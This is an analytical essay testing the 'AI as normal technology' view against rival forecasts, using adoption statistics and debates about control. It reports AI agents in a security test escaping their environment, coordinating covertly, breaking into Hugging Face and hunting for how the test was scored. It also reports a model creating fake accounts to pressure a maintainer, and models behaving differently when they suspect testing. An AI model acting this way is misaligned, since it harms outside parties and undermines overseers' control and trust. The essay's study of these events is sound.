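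However, a system might behave well during tests and badly once it had enough power, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside the systems they test, and better AI helps them detect deception. If developers miss something, defences outside the model remain, such as financial controls and hardened infrastructure.

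The AI Futures Project makes two objections to calling AI catastrophe a "speculative" risk. First, it argues that nuclear war and AI catastrophe differ only in degree. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, so those forecasters also rely on judgement. Second, it argues that calling a risk speculative encourages people to ignore it. The people whom the economist Tyler Cowen called "base-raters" in March 2020 treated uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety. They thought a terrible pandemic unlikely even if they couldn't say exactly why.

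The first objection seems right, since few large risks are purely one sort or the other. The second is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to fund research on the uncertainty and to adopt policies that help no matter which view is correct.

 The label does commit them to something, though. If observation can settle the matter, then some observations ought to make them more worried.

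The chatbot Grok is a counterexample to the claim about early tests. In 2025 it received an untested update, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project cites this as evidence that AI spreads quickly, but the episode also shows that failing a public test may have very little consequence for a system.

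Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mixes definitions, factual claims and advice, and events bear on each differently:

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability differs from power | Definition | No event, though the distinction would be of little use if capable systems regularly took power for themselves |
| AI cannot surpass people who have AI's help | Mostly definition | Many important tasks in which the human partner adds nothing |
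| People can keep very capable systems from gaining dangerous power | Factual claim | A system that gets past strong limits that its operator had kept in place |
| Poor control is bad business, so firms will avoid it | Factual claim | Firms that skip basic precautions and prosper |
| Unreliable systems fail early tests before anyone trusts them | Factual claim | A system that passes its tests and does serious harm later, or does the harm during a test |
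| Catastrophic misalignment is speculative | Definition plus a factual claim | Evidence that the risk is clearly above zero |
| Society should limit AI's power and not depend on alignment | Advice | No event by itself, but the advice loses its grounds if the factual claims fail |

### Passwords against a spy agency

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In one version of its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. Its members doubt that control would work on anything much more capable.

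They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, which nothing can stop, and not-Mossad, which a good password can. Ordinary computer security works because defenders know which programs they can trust, attackers have limited resources, and no hacker can escape the law forever or rewrite it. A hostile superintelligence would violate all three assumptions. Spy agencies face opponents of that kind, and they care a great deal about their own staff's loyalty, which is the human version of alignment.

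Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Mossad is dangerous because it has a state's money, staff and legal protection. Those are forms of power, and an AI system has them only if it acquires them. Spy agencies also don't rely on loyalty alone. They restrict what each employee can see, which limits the damage one traitor can do. The analogy therefore supports using both loyalty and restricted access. It favours the AI Futures Project more strongly if a system can acquire a state's resources by being clever, which is what the two sides originally disagreed about.

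### Attackers need not wait

Derek Thompson's objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) concerns misuse and does not depend on superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, so safety has to depend on the balance between attackers and defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about the balance between attackers and defenders because of what happened with earlier tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading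 shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk again.

Thompson thought that such dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an intervention as more extraordinary the more it restricts people before harm occurs, burdens firms that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule such measures out, but they doubt that restricting models would work for long. Governments were able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Kapoor and Narayanan would use those months for defence, for example by testing hospital systems for flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

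This position is coherent, but it is less reassuring than the economic argument. Hospitals stay slow to reorganize without any government programme to keep them that way. A favourable balance between attackers and defenders has to be built and paid for, and according to "AI as Normal Technology" itself, governments were not doing much of either. The concession also applies to more than human criminals. An AI agent that escapes from a test is an attacker from its victim's point of view, even if no organization has adopted it.

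### The break-ins of summer 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent in its infrastructure, as the Institute for Security and Technology recounts in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

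OpenAI was testing the computer security skills of two of its models, one of them not yet public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that the models broke out of a supposedly secure test environment to steal the answers. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days investigating and produced a 91-page report, according to the newsletter Platformer. In its August 2026 account, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. However, they seemed to be looking mainly for how the test was scored rather than for the answers.

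The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar incident in July with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. During a security test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported no resulting harm. Its researchers replayed the scenario and published the results in October. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when they asked it separately.

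In both cases the testers had switched off some safeguards. OpenAI's researchers did so on purpose, according to Axios's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), and the institute ran its test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Testing a model's most dangerous capabilities requires conditions like these, but they also make containment more important.

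### What each side can infer

People who hold the superintelligence view emphasize that the agents obtained access nobody had given them. Capability turned into power, the step Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to block. This also happened while the model was in development and unreleased, whereas their second core claim locates risk in deployment. The British replay adds evidence that the problem was partly alignment, since the model caused the harm despite knowing about it. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, 80,000 Hours accepts that the damage so far has been small, but its staff think a loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within 1 to 10 years.

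Many security specialists drew a different lesson. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, analysts at the security company Recorded Future emphasised how OpenAI had run the test. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, warned that self-serving hype about rogue AI would lead regulators to the wrong remedies. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, objected to the word "rogue" because it shifts attention from managers' decisions to the model's behaviour, which helps the company's legal defence.

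In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) tried to combine the two readings in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions, but they rejected the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old security methods. They consider controlling AI agents an unsolved problem, which people will manage as agents improve only if they invest enough. They still expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment.

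They also acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They said they had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and that a field like computer security could therefore move much faster than others.

The second admission damages the original argument most, because the prediction that market forces would produce good control depended on the point conceded. The episode fits the history of steamboats and meatpacking better than that of self-driving cars, because OpenAI ran the test but Hugging Face suffered the break-in. Whether OpenAI bears the cost depends on the law. By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating, and California sued OpenAI on November 16. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law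 to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, which is consistent with their earlier remarks about regulation but gives regulation a larger role.

The incidents are weaker evidence on whether strong limits can hold. OpenAI did have limits in place, and the agents got past them, so this was not pure neglect. But the limits were evidently poor, and nobody has shown that the agents could have beaten good ones. Known methods would plausibly have worked, but the incidents did not test them. The phrase "normal accident" in the Foundation for American Innovation's title raises a less comfortable possibility. The sociologist Charles Perrow used it for accidents that are bound to happen eventually in complex, tightly connected systems, even when their operators are careful.

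Like the robot that steals paperclips, the agents failed an early test before anyone trusted them with important work. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that failing a test is safe, and these tests harmed or endangered outsiders. Passing a test may also mean less than it used to, because the British institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

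Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the timing supports their prediction that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually, since these agents attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. Hugging Face did catch the intruder, but public disclosure was less reliable, and a gradual increase in danger gives society time to react only if someone discloses it. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail, as Platformer pointed out. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, the journalist Glyn Moody (2026) described another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated one of its administrators. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for months before it became public.

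The attack also provided some evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's side of the argument with Thompson. Platformer reported that when Hugging Face needed AI to help fight off the agents, it could not use the leading American models and turned to Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made limits on the American models' security capabilities a condition of their release. Those limits did not stop the attack, which came from inside a laboratory, and they kept Hugging Face from using the models to defend itself.

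## Which forecasts does the view make, and how do they depend on the core?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that they hoped would tell people whether AI is behaving like normal technology. They never collected them in one place. The main ones are these:

| Forecast, in the essay's words where possible | Date | What to measure | What would count against it |
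|---|---|---|---|
| "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow" | "decades", with no end year | Productivity growth, and the share of working time that involves AI | Several years of growth far above past rates, with AI as the main cause |
| "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks" | None | How many consequential decisions people hand to modern AI, rather than how many professionals have tried it | Hospitals, courts and banks routinely hand over such decisions within a few years of a new model |
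| Sudden automation of much of the economy is "implausible" | None | The share of tasks that AI does alone, sector by sector | Many sectors automate much of their work at about the same time |
| "an increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks will be related to AI control" | None | Time that workers spend specifying, monitoring and checking AI's work | AI takes over many tasks while that time stays flat or falls |
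| "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense" | None | Sales and losses of firms with weak and with strong controls | Firms with weak controls keep winning customers and pay little for failures |
| AI development will see "a gradual increase in the role of automation" | None | The share of research that AI does without people, and the speed of progress | Within months, AI goes from assisting researchers to running the whole process |
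| AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events | None | Accuracy on the same questions, against trained teams with simple tools | A clear lead for AI that lasts over many questions |
| Nor will it do so at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest" | None | Trials in which giving in costs people something serious | AI regularly succeeds where skilled human persuaders fail |

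Narayanan and Kapoor rarely named a measure or a result that would refute a forecast, so the last two columns are mostly inferences from their arguments. They insisted that anyone measuring adoption should consider how intensely people use AI and whether it helps workers or replaces them. They also singled out the adoption rate of new AI applications as worth watching, because very fast adoption could leave regulators no time to act.

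Only the forecast of slow economic effects has a timescale, and "decades" is a loose one. It is also a median forecast, so a single outcome can hardly refute it. Someone whose median is 30 years thinks a shorter wait is about as likely as a longer one. If the transformation took 12 years, that might be a mild surprise or a serious error, depending on the probability Narayanan and Kapoor had given to so short a wait. They gave no probabilities, and they argue in the essay that estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation. In their view, AI risk offers neither records of similar events, which insurers use to price car accidents, nor known rules, which poker players use to work out odds. Their caution is reasonable, but without probabilities nobody can score their forecasts the way we score a weather forecaster's.

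### From the core to a date

According to the core claims, many steps separate a new capability from its effects, and a system cannot remove outside limits by improving its own design. The claims don't include an estimate of how many years the steps take.

A toy model with invented figures shows what is missing. Suppose that an industry has to go through *n* rounds of building an AI product, using it and learning from the results before AI transforms it, and that each round takes *d* years. The transformation then takes

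T = n × d

years. With 15 rounds of two years each, T is 30 years. If each round took three months, T would be less than four years. The core could be true in both cases.

To reach "decades", Narayanan and Kapoor need further assumptions that make *n* or *d* large. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, picks apart their argument to find what it depends on. Together with their own text, it suggests four:

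- AI meets barriers about as strong as those that slowed electricity, computers and the internet.
- Developers have to learn from real use, because much of what an organization knows is unwritten and privacy rules or trade secrets keep other information out of training data.
- Competition does not push firms and governments into reckless adoption.
- AI does not wear the barriers down once people start using it.

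The fourth assumption goes further than the core claim about outside limits. Even if a system can't remove a regulation by redesigning itself, it might help its users complete the required paperwork in a tenth of the time.

Opponents have attacked all four. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to a job, whereas factories had to reorganize around electricity. It also suggests that start-ups or lightly regulated countries might outcompete cautious rivals, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It also thinks that the amount of data a system needs to learn can fall, and sees no reason for it to stop falling at the amount humans need. In the toy model, a lower data requirement would reduce both *n* and *d*.

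Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their optimism about accidents might be wrong if AI's competitive benefits were so great that arms races became an exception to the usual patterns.

Some of the forecasts need different assumptions. The forecast that market forces will favour well-controlled AI holds only if firms that cut corners also bear the consequences. The predictions about elections and persuasion barely depend on the causal chain. They assume that many important tasks have a high *irreducible error*, which nobody can avoid because events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to that limit. AI could become far better than any human at predicting elections while hospitals still adopted it as slowly as before. Persuasion matters more to the core, because people enforce many of the outside limits and AI might persuade them to stop.

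### When a forecast fails

If, between 2028 and 2030, insurers in most rich countries let AI decide nearly all claims without human review, including large disputed ones, that would contradict the forecast that AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks.

A defender might first question whether the task belongs in that category, but this defence would be weak because deciding a large disputed claim is clearly consequential. Narayanan and Kapoor do warn that labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk" can be a mistake, since its tasks range from automated decisions about people to reading text from scanned forms.

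The core and the assumptions together implied that the change would be slow, and it was fast. At least one of them must therefore be false, but logic alone cannot establish which. Astronomers faced the same problem when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, because the error could have been in Newton's laws or in the assumed number of planets. An investigation could narrow it down. If governments had suspended their rules to help domestic insurers compete, the assumption about competition would be the obvious one to reject. If the new systems had learned each insurer's unwritten routines from a week of old emails, it would be the assumption about learning from real use. The core could still be true in either case. It would be much harder to defend if the systems had deceived auditors and regulators and nobody could make them stop.

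The claim that past technologies are the default guide to AI would be the easiest to protect from refutation. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the insurers as specific evidence that AI is different, drop the comparison, and say they had always allowed for this.

Lakatos wanted a repair to a theory to predict something new. If competition between governments explains the surprise, then insurers in countries that kept their rules should still be slow to change, which anyone could check. If those insurers had changed just as quickly, the appeal to competition would look like a failed repair, as the proposed planet Vulcan was.

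### How many assumptions could fall?

If the assumption about competition were the only one to fail, the core would still offer useful guidance, because regulators could try to end a race to cut safety as they did with steamboats and meatpacking. But if the barriers to adoption were also weak, regulators might have only a year or two to do what previously took decades. The core would then be reduced to its weak form, that some steps separate a new model from its effects, and might offer little guidance.

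*Lab vs. Life* reduces the whole case to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it no longer fits the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in the loop and maintain other safety measures, which becomes harder to stick to as AI grows more capable and letting it act freely becomes more tempting. Kapoor and Narayanan's verdict on the break-ins of summer 2026 was that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions, which suggests that people may neglect safety even before the prediction fails.

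### What Narayanan told Cotra

Narayanan made his clearest commitments when Ajeya Cotra questioned him in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025. Cotra, an adviser at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, thought AI might transform the world within a few years. The two looked for observations that would distinguish their views. Narayanan said that a claim like "the external world limits the speed of AI development" was too broad for a forecasting site but still testable. He wanted people to collect many indicators for each worldview and then judge which worldview fitted the evidence better.

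Cotra proposed the most concrete test, asking Narayanan to imagine that a fairly general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026. It would work out of the box, send emails and book flights, and be good enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan replied that this would "definitely be a big shift" and would "significantly change my evaluation", though he did not promise to abandon his framework. He thought several barriers stood in the way, including unreliability, cost, a poor grasp of context, and prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in a web page or message that the system reads). If developers overcame all of them in a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how they had done it so quickly.

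The two years end this month, and the evidence is mixed. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, accepted that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They were discussing Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They called Google's claim of a "single prompt" misleading because the prompt was thousands of lines long, but they thought the agents' ability to keep working was real.

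Ordinary life had changed much less, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and wrote that people who liked it saw it as a way to make fun images or a better Google search. That counts somewhat against the arrival of Cotra's assistant, since Narayanan expected many people to use one that worked. However, people might also ignore an excellent assistant out of habit, as the normal technology view would predict, so low use cannot settle whether the assistant works. To settle that, somebody would have to count the costly mistakes that assistants make with real inboxes and bookings. Narayanan would also have to say whether he wants to use one, because the test depends on his opinion.

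He and Cotra discussed several other results that would change his mind:

- Skills that a system learns in games transfer to open-ended tasks, or developers build truly convincing simulations of such tasks.
- A small team builds an agent that reliably does the shopping or plans a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A laboratory develops a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, with little or no practice in the real world.
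- AI companies rapidly let AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move significant amounts of money.

The first three bear on the assumption that developers have to learn from real use. Narayanan was willing to ignore the wedding planner's cost because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

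His answer about AI companies is harder to interpret. He called such internal use "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views", but in the same conversation he predicted that the effects on everyone else would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan again argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Perhaps he meant that he would keep the prediction but hold it less confidently, though he did not say how much less.

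In May, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged (cited in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). METR later estimated, in a report that Anthropic commissioned, that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed most of that acceleration to AI's help with code, with substantial uncertainty. Cotra, however, described AI having authority over staff and budgets, which is different from writing most of the code. She also imagined a clear view into the companies, whereas Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

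Cotra gave a good explanation of why she and Narayanan kept talking past each other. Narayanan was asking when AI will have replaced *every* worker, which depends on the most cautious employers and regulators. She was asking where *some* explosive consequence will occur first, which may depend on people who ignore regulations. The forecasts about the economy mostly concern Narayanan's question, and they could all come true even if Cotra's fears did too.

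### The joint statement

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor put dates on several of their expectations in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with some of their best-known opponents, members of the *AI 2027* group. The statement, published in the magazine Asterisk, sets out what the two sides agree on (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It grew out of a workshop in July, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

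Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Date | Expectation | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 or 2028 | AI may match or beat human experts on the leading benchmarks of 2025 | Both groups |
| Early 2029 | The world probably looks "basically like it does today": no strong AGI, people still do most work, and AI cannot independently discover new science | Both groups, the *AI 2027* authors "only barely" |
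| End of 2029 | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website | Both groups |
| Within a decade | Nobody develops and deploys strong AGI | Narayanan and Kapoor; the *AI 2027* authors think it more likely than not that somebody will |
| The next 50 years | People outperform the best AI in many jobs | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The expectations about benchmarks and flight booking rule out very little. The statement says that saturated benchmarks are "possible" and that nobody would be very surprised if AI still bungled a booking in 2029, so neither group would be wrong if the opposite happened. The forecasts in a footnote rule out more. The *AI 2027* group thinks developers will probably fix such unreliability within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will likely take much longer.

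The decade-long forecast is the most valuable, because Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI in that time, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development. People could still disagree about whether it had happened. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and *AI as Normal Technology* says that people won't necessarily know whether somebody has built it, even afterwards.

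The expectation about new science is harder to test because the statement doesn't define what counts as new science. Narayanan and Kapoor expect drug trials and experiments on organizations to slow science down, but a mathematical proof needs neither, and it is unclear whether a proof that an AI found unaided would count. Both groups shared this expectation, so its failure would be little evidence for one group's view over the other's.

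### Why they will not describe 2035

The *AI 2027* group has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor for a scenario of their own and considers the lack of one a deficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor have refused for several reasons, one of which is that people don't know enough to imagine the future beyond a certain point. In the 1770s it might have been useful to think about what an industrial society would need, but nobody could have predicted electricity or computers. Narayanan told Cotra that a world of companies run entirely by AI was beyond that point, so discussing it now was not even meaningful.

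Narayanan and Kapoor also think that human choices leave the future open, and they doubt that anyone could judge competing scenarios fairly. The two camps cannot agree even on how fast AI is spreading today, when there are data, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather work on measuring the present. The questions that forecasting sites can settle are often too narrow to help. In 2025, for example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the site defined parity by performance on exam questions.

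The case for writing scenarios anyway is that they expose mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 as evidence that social effects are hard to predict, but they could identify his errors only because he had put his predictions in writing. Cotra's more urgent worry was that if companies use AI mainly to speed up their own research, the dangerous period might last only a few years and be mostly invisible from outside. By the time people could foresee the world that would follow, it could be too late to prepare for it.

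Narayanan answered that policy needs a continuous, real-world measure that shows the danger approaching. Without one, he said, the argument has the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. He supported making companies reveal more about their internal use of AI, which would address part of Cotra's worry without relying on any scenario.

His caution makes sense for 2045 or for a world without human managers. It is less convincing for the early 2030s, especially since he and Kapoor have already made forecasts for early 2029 and for jobs over the next 50 years. If they can predict that people will still outperform AI in many jobs in the 2070s, they can presumably say something about which jobs people will still do better in 2035.

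## Has AI spread faster than the view predicted?

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about how fast AI was spreading came from a single American survey. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, asked about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 whether they used generative AI. In August 2024, 39.4 percent did, and 28 percent of workers used it for their jobs. But only 10.6 percent of workers had used it every workday of the previous week, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). On the days when workers used it, three quarters of them spent an hour or less on it.

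In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor rounded the headline figure to 40 percent and contrasted it with the share of work hours that AI assisted, which was only 0.5 to 3.5 percent. They said this meant a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

### Where the productivity estimate came from

The survey did not measure that gain. The economists assumed that AI makes people 25 percent more productive at the tasks they use it for, the median result of five randomized studies, as they explained in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*. They then multiplied:

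- Low estimate: 0.5% of hours × 0.25 = 0.125%
- High estimate: 3.5% of hours × 0.25 = 0.875%

The 25 percent is a gain in output per hour, which means a 20 percent saving in time, because a worker who is 25 percent more productive finishes an hour's work in 48 minutes. The bigger problem is that ordinary workers may gain more or less than people in an experiment. The economists called their estimate "highly speculative", as CFO Dive reported, but Narayanan and Kapoor repeated it without that warning.

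By February 2025, two months before the essay appeared, Bick and colleagues had replaced the assumption. They added a second round of the survey, raised their estimate of assisted hours to between 1 and 5 percent, and asked users how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. Users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours on average. Since about 26.5 percent of workers were users, that came to 1.4 percent of all work hours. Using a standard model of the economy, Bick and colleagues estimated a potential productivity gain of 1.1 percent, which is above the range in the essay. The revised figure is still small, so the essay's argument holds, but Narayanan and Kapoor used an outdated estimate that happened to favour them.

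### The personal computer comparison

The survey made headlines because generative AI seemed to be spreading faster than the personal computer had. About 40 percent of adults used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, while 20 percent used a PC three years after IBM launched its first one in 1981. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignored hours of use. They wrote that, depending on the measure, it was "quite possible" that generative AI had spread much more slowly than PCs.

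Bick and colleagues found that AI's lead over PCs came from use outside work, where 34 percent of people used AI and 5 percent had used a PC at a similar stage. At work, 27 percent used AI after two years and 25 percent used PCs after three. These figures supported Narayanan and Kapoor's caution. However, the government survey that supplied the PC figures did not measure how intensively people used their computers, so it cannot show that PC use was more intensive.

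AI's lead over the PC, once limited to use at home, has since extended to work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, exactly three years after ChatGPT's release. The PC had reached 25 percent at the same age. AI's low price probably still explains part of the lead.

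### The newest figures

Bick, Blandin and Deming have continued their survey every quarter. They ask workers "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and ask everyone a similar question about other uses. The results appear in their data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and in the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. They have also revised the old figures upwards, so the fair comparison for the latest figure, 6.3 percent of hours, is the revised 2024 figure of 4.1 percent. Comparing it with the essay's 0.5 to 3.5 percent would overstate the growth.

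The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. Its latest results are in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). The news site KSL reported Gallup's results from a year earlier, which were based on a sample of more than 22,000 workers.

The US Census Bureau sends questions to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the past two weeks. The older question covered only "producing goods or services", and the new wording raised measured use from about 10 to 17 percent almost immediately, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* provides the starting figure under the new wording, and Lichtenberg (2026) provides the latest in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

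| Source | What it counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | 44.6% (third quarter of 2024) | 61.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| St. Louis Fed | Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (same) | 39.2% (same) |
| St. Louis Fed | Work hours assisted by it | 4.1% (roughly the same) | 6.3% (same) |
| St. Louis Fed | Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% (roughly the same) | 2.2% (same) |
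| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Nearly half (fall 2025) | 53% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work daily | 12% (fall 2025) | 16% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Census Bureau | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (reported December 2026) |

Businesses have taken up AI faster than they expected. Lichtenberg reports that the Census figure for AI use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, and that 28.2 percent of firms expect to be using AI in another six months.

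Other sources give much higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the American businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. Nearly nine in ten respondents to the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organization regularly used AI in at least one function. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and more than a third of them worked for organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

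Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The Census figures count a corporation with 10,000 employees the same as a corner shop. Allen notes that 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ 56 percent of workers. Large firms use AI more, so a survey that weights firms by their number of employees gives a higher figure. In one such survey of executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78 percent of the workforce. That is a reasonable upper limit on the share of workers with access to AI at work, but many of them may never use it.

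### Why breadth and intensity diverge

Trying AI takes a minute and is often free, and a survey can count someone as a user after one question to a chatbot. Using AI for a large part of a job requires learning what it does well and checking its results, so the number of users can grow long before they use it for much of their work.

The American figures fit this explanation. In 2026 about 39 percent of workers used generative AI in a given week, but it assisted only 6.3 percent of work hours. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that the average weekly user had AI assistance for about 16 percent of their hours, or between six and seven hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation for 2024 gives 14.5 percent. Roughly three quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users, and the rest from existing users relying on it more. Each assisted hour saved about 23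 minutes in 2024 and 21 in 2026, although the models had improved greatly in between. These are workers' own estimates, so the small fall may not be meaningful, but a large improvement should have been visible.

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40 percent of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Firm Data on AI*, which surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

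But Gallup's daily figure was 8 percent in mid-2025, according to Allen, so it doubled in little more than a year. Daily users are the most likely to reorganize their work around AI. If this growth continues, the gap between breadth and intensity of use should start to close.

### Deployment is not diffusion

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give a figure for the gap between access and use. Almost a year after OpenAI added the slower "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, keen users themselves, found this "pretty depressing".

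GPT-5's automatic switch complicates the example because it increased the use of these models without requiring anyone to learn anything or change a habit. Users had needed to select the models from a menu, and OpenAI removed that barrier with one product update. Some obstacles to diffusion may be this easy to remove, but others, such as rules about who can sign a contract, are not. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deployment is not diffusion, but that distinction doesn't show how long diffusion will lag behind deployment.

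They also criticized a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other famous services. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use to people until their friends joined. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. Threads and Pokémon Go grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads then proved "something of a dud". The chart also stops after two months. A year later ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users, so its growth had slowed sharply.

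Their criticism of the chart is right, but ChatGPT did not lose users after its fast start the way Threads did. OpenAI was reporting more than 300 million weekly users by December 2024, as Bick and colleagues note, and the share of American adults using generative AI has risen every quarter since.

### The case that diffusion is fast

The AI Futures Project thinks AI may be the fastest-spreading technology ever. In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it cited a survey in which 62 percent of programmers used AI for coding, and another in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Cursor, an AI coding tool, claimed a million daily users. The group predicted that these numbers would never be lower.

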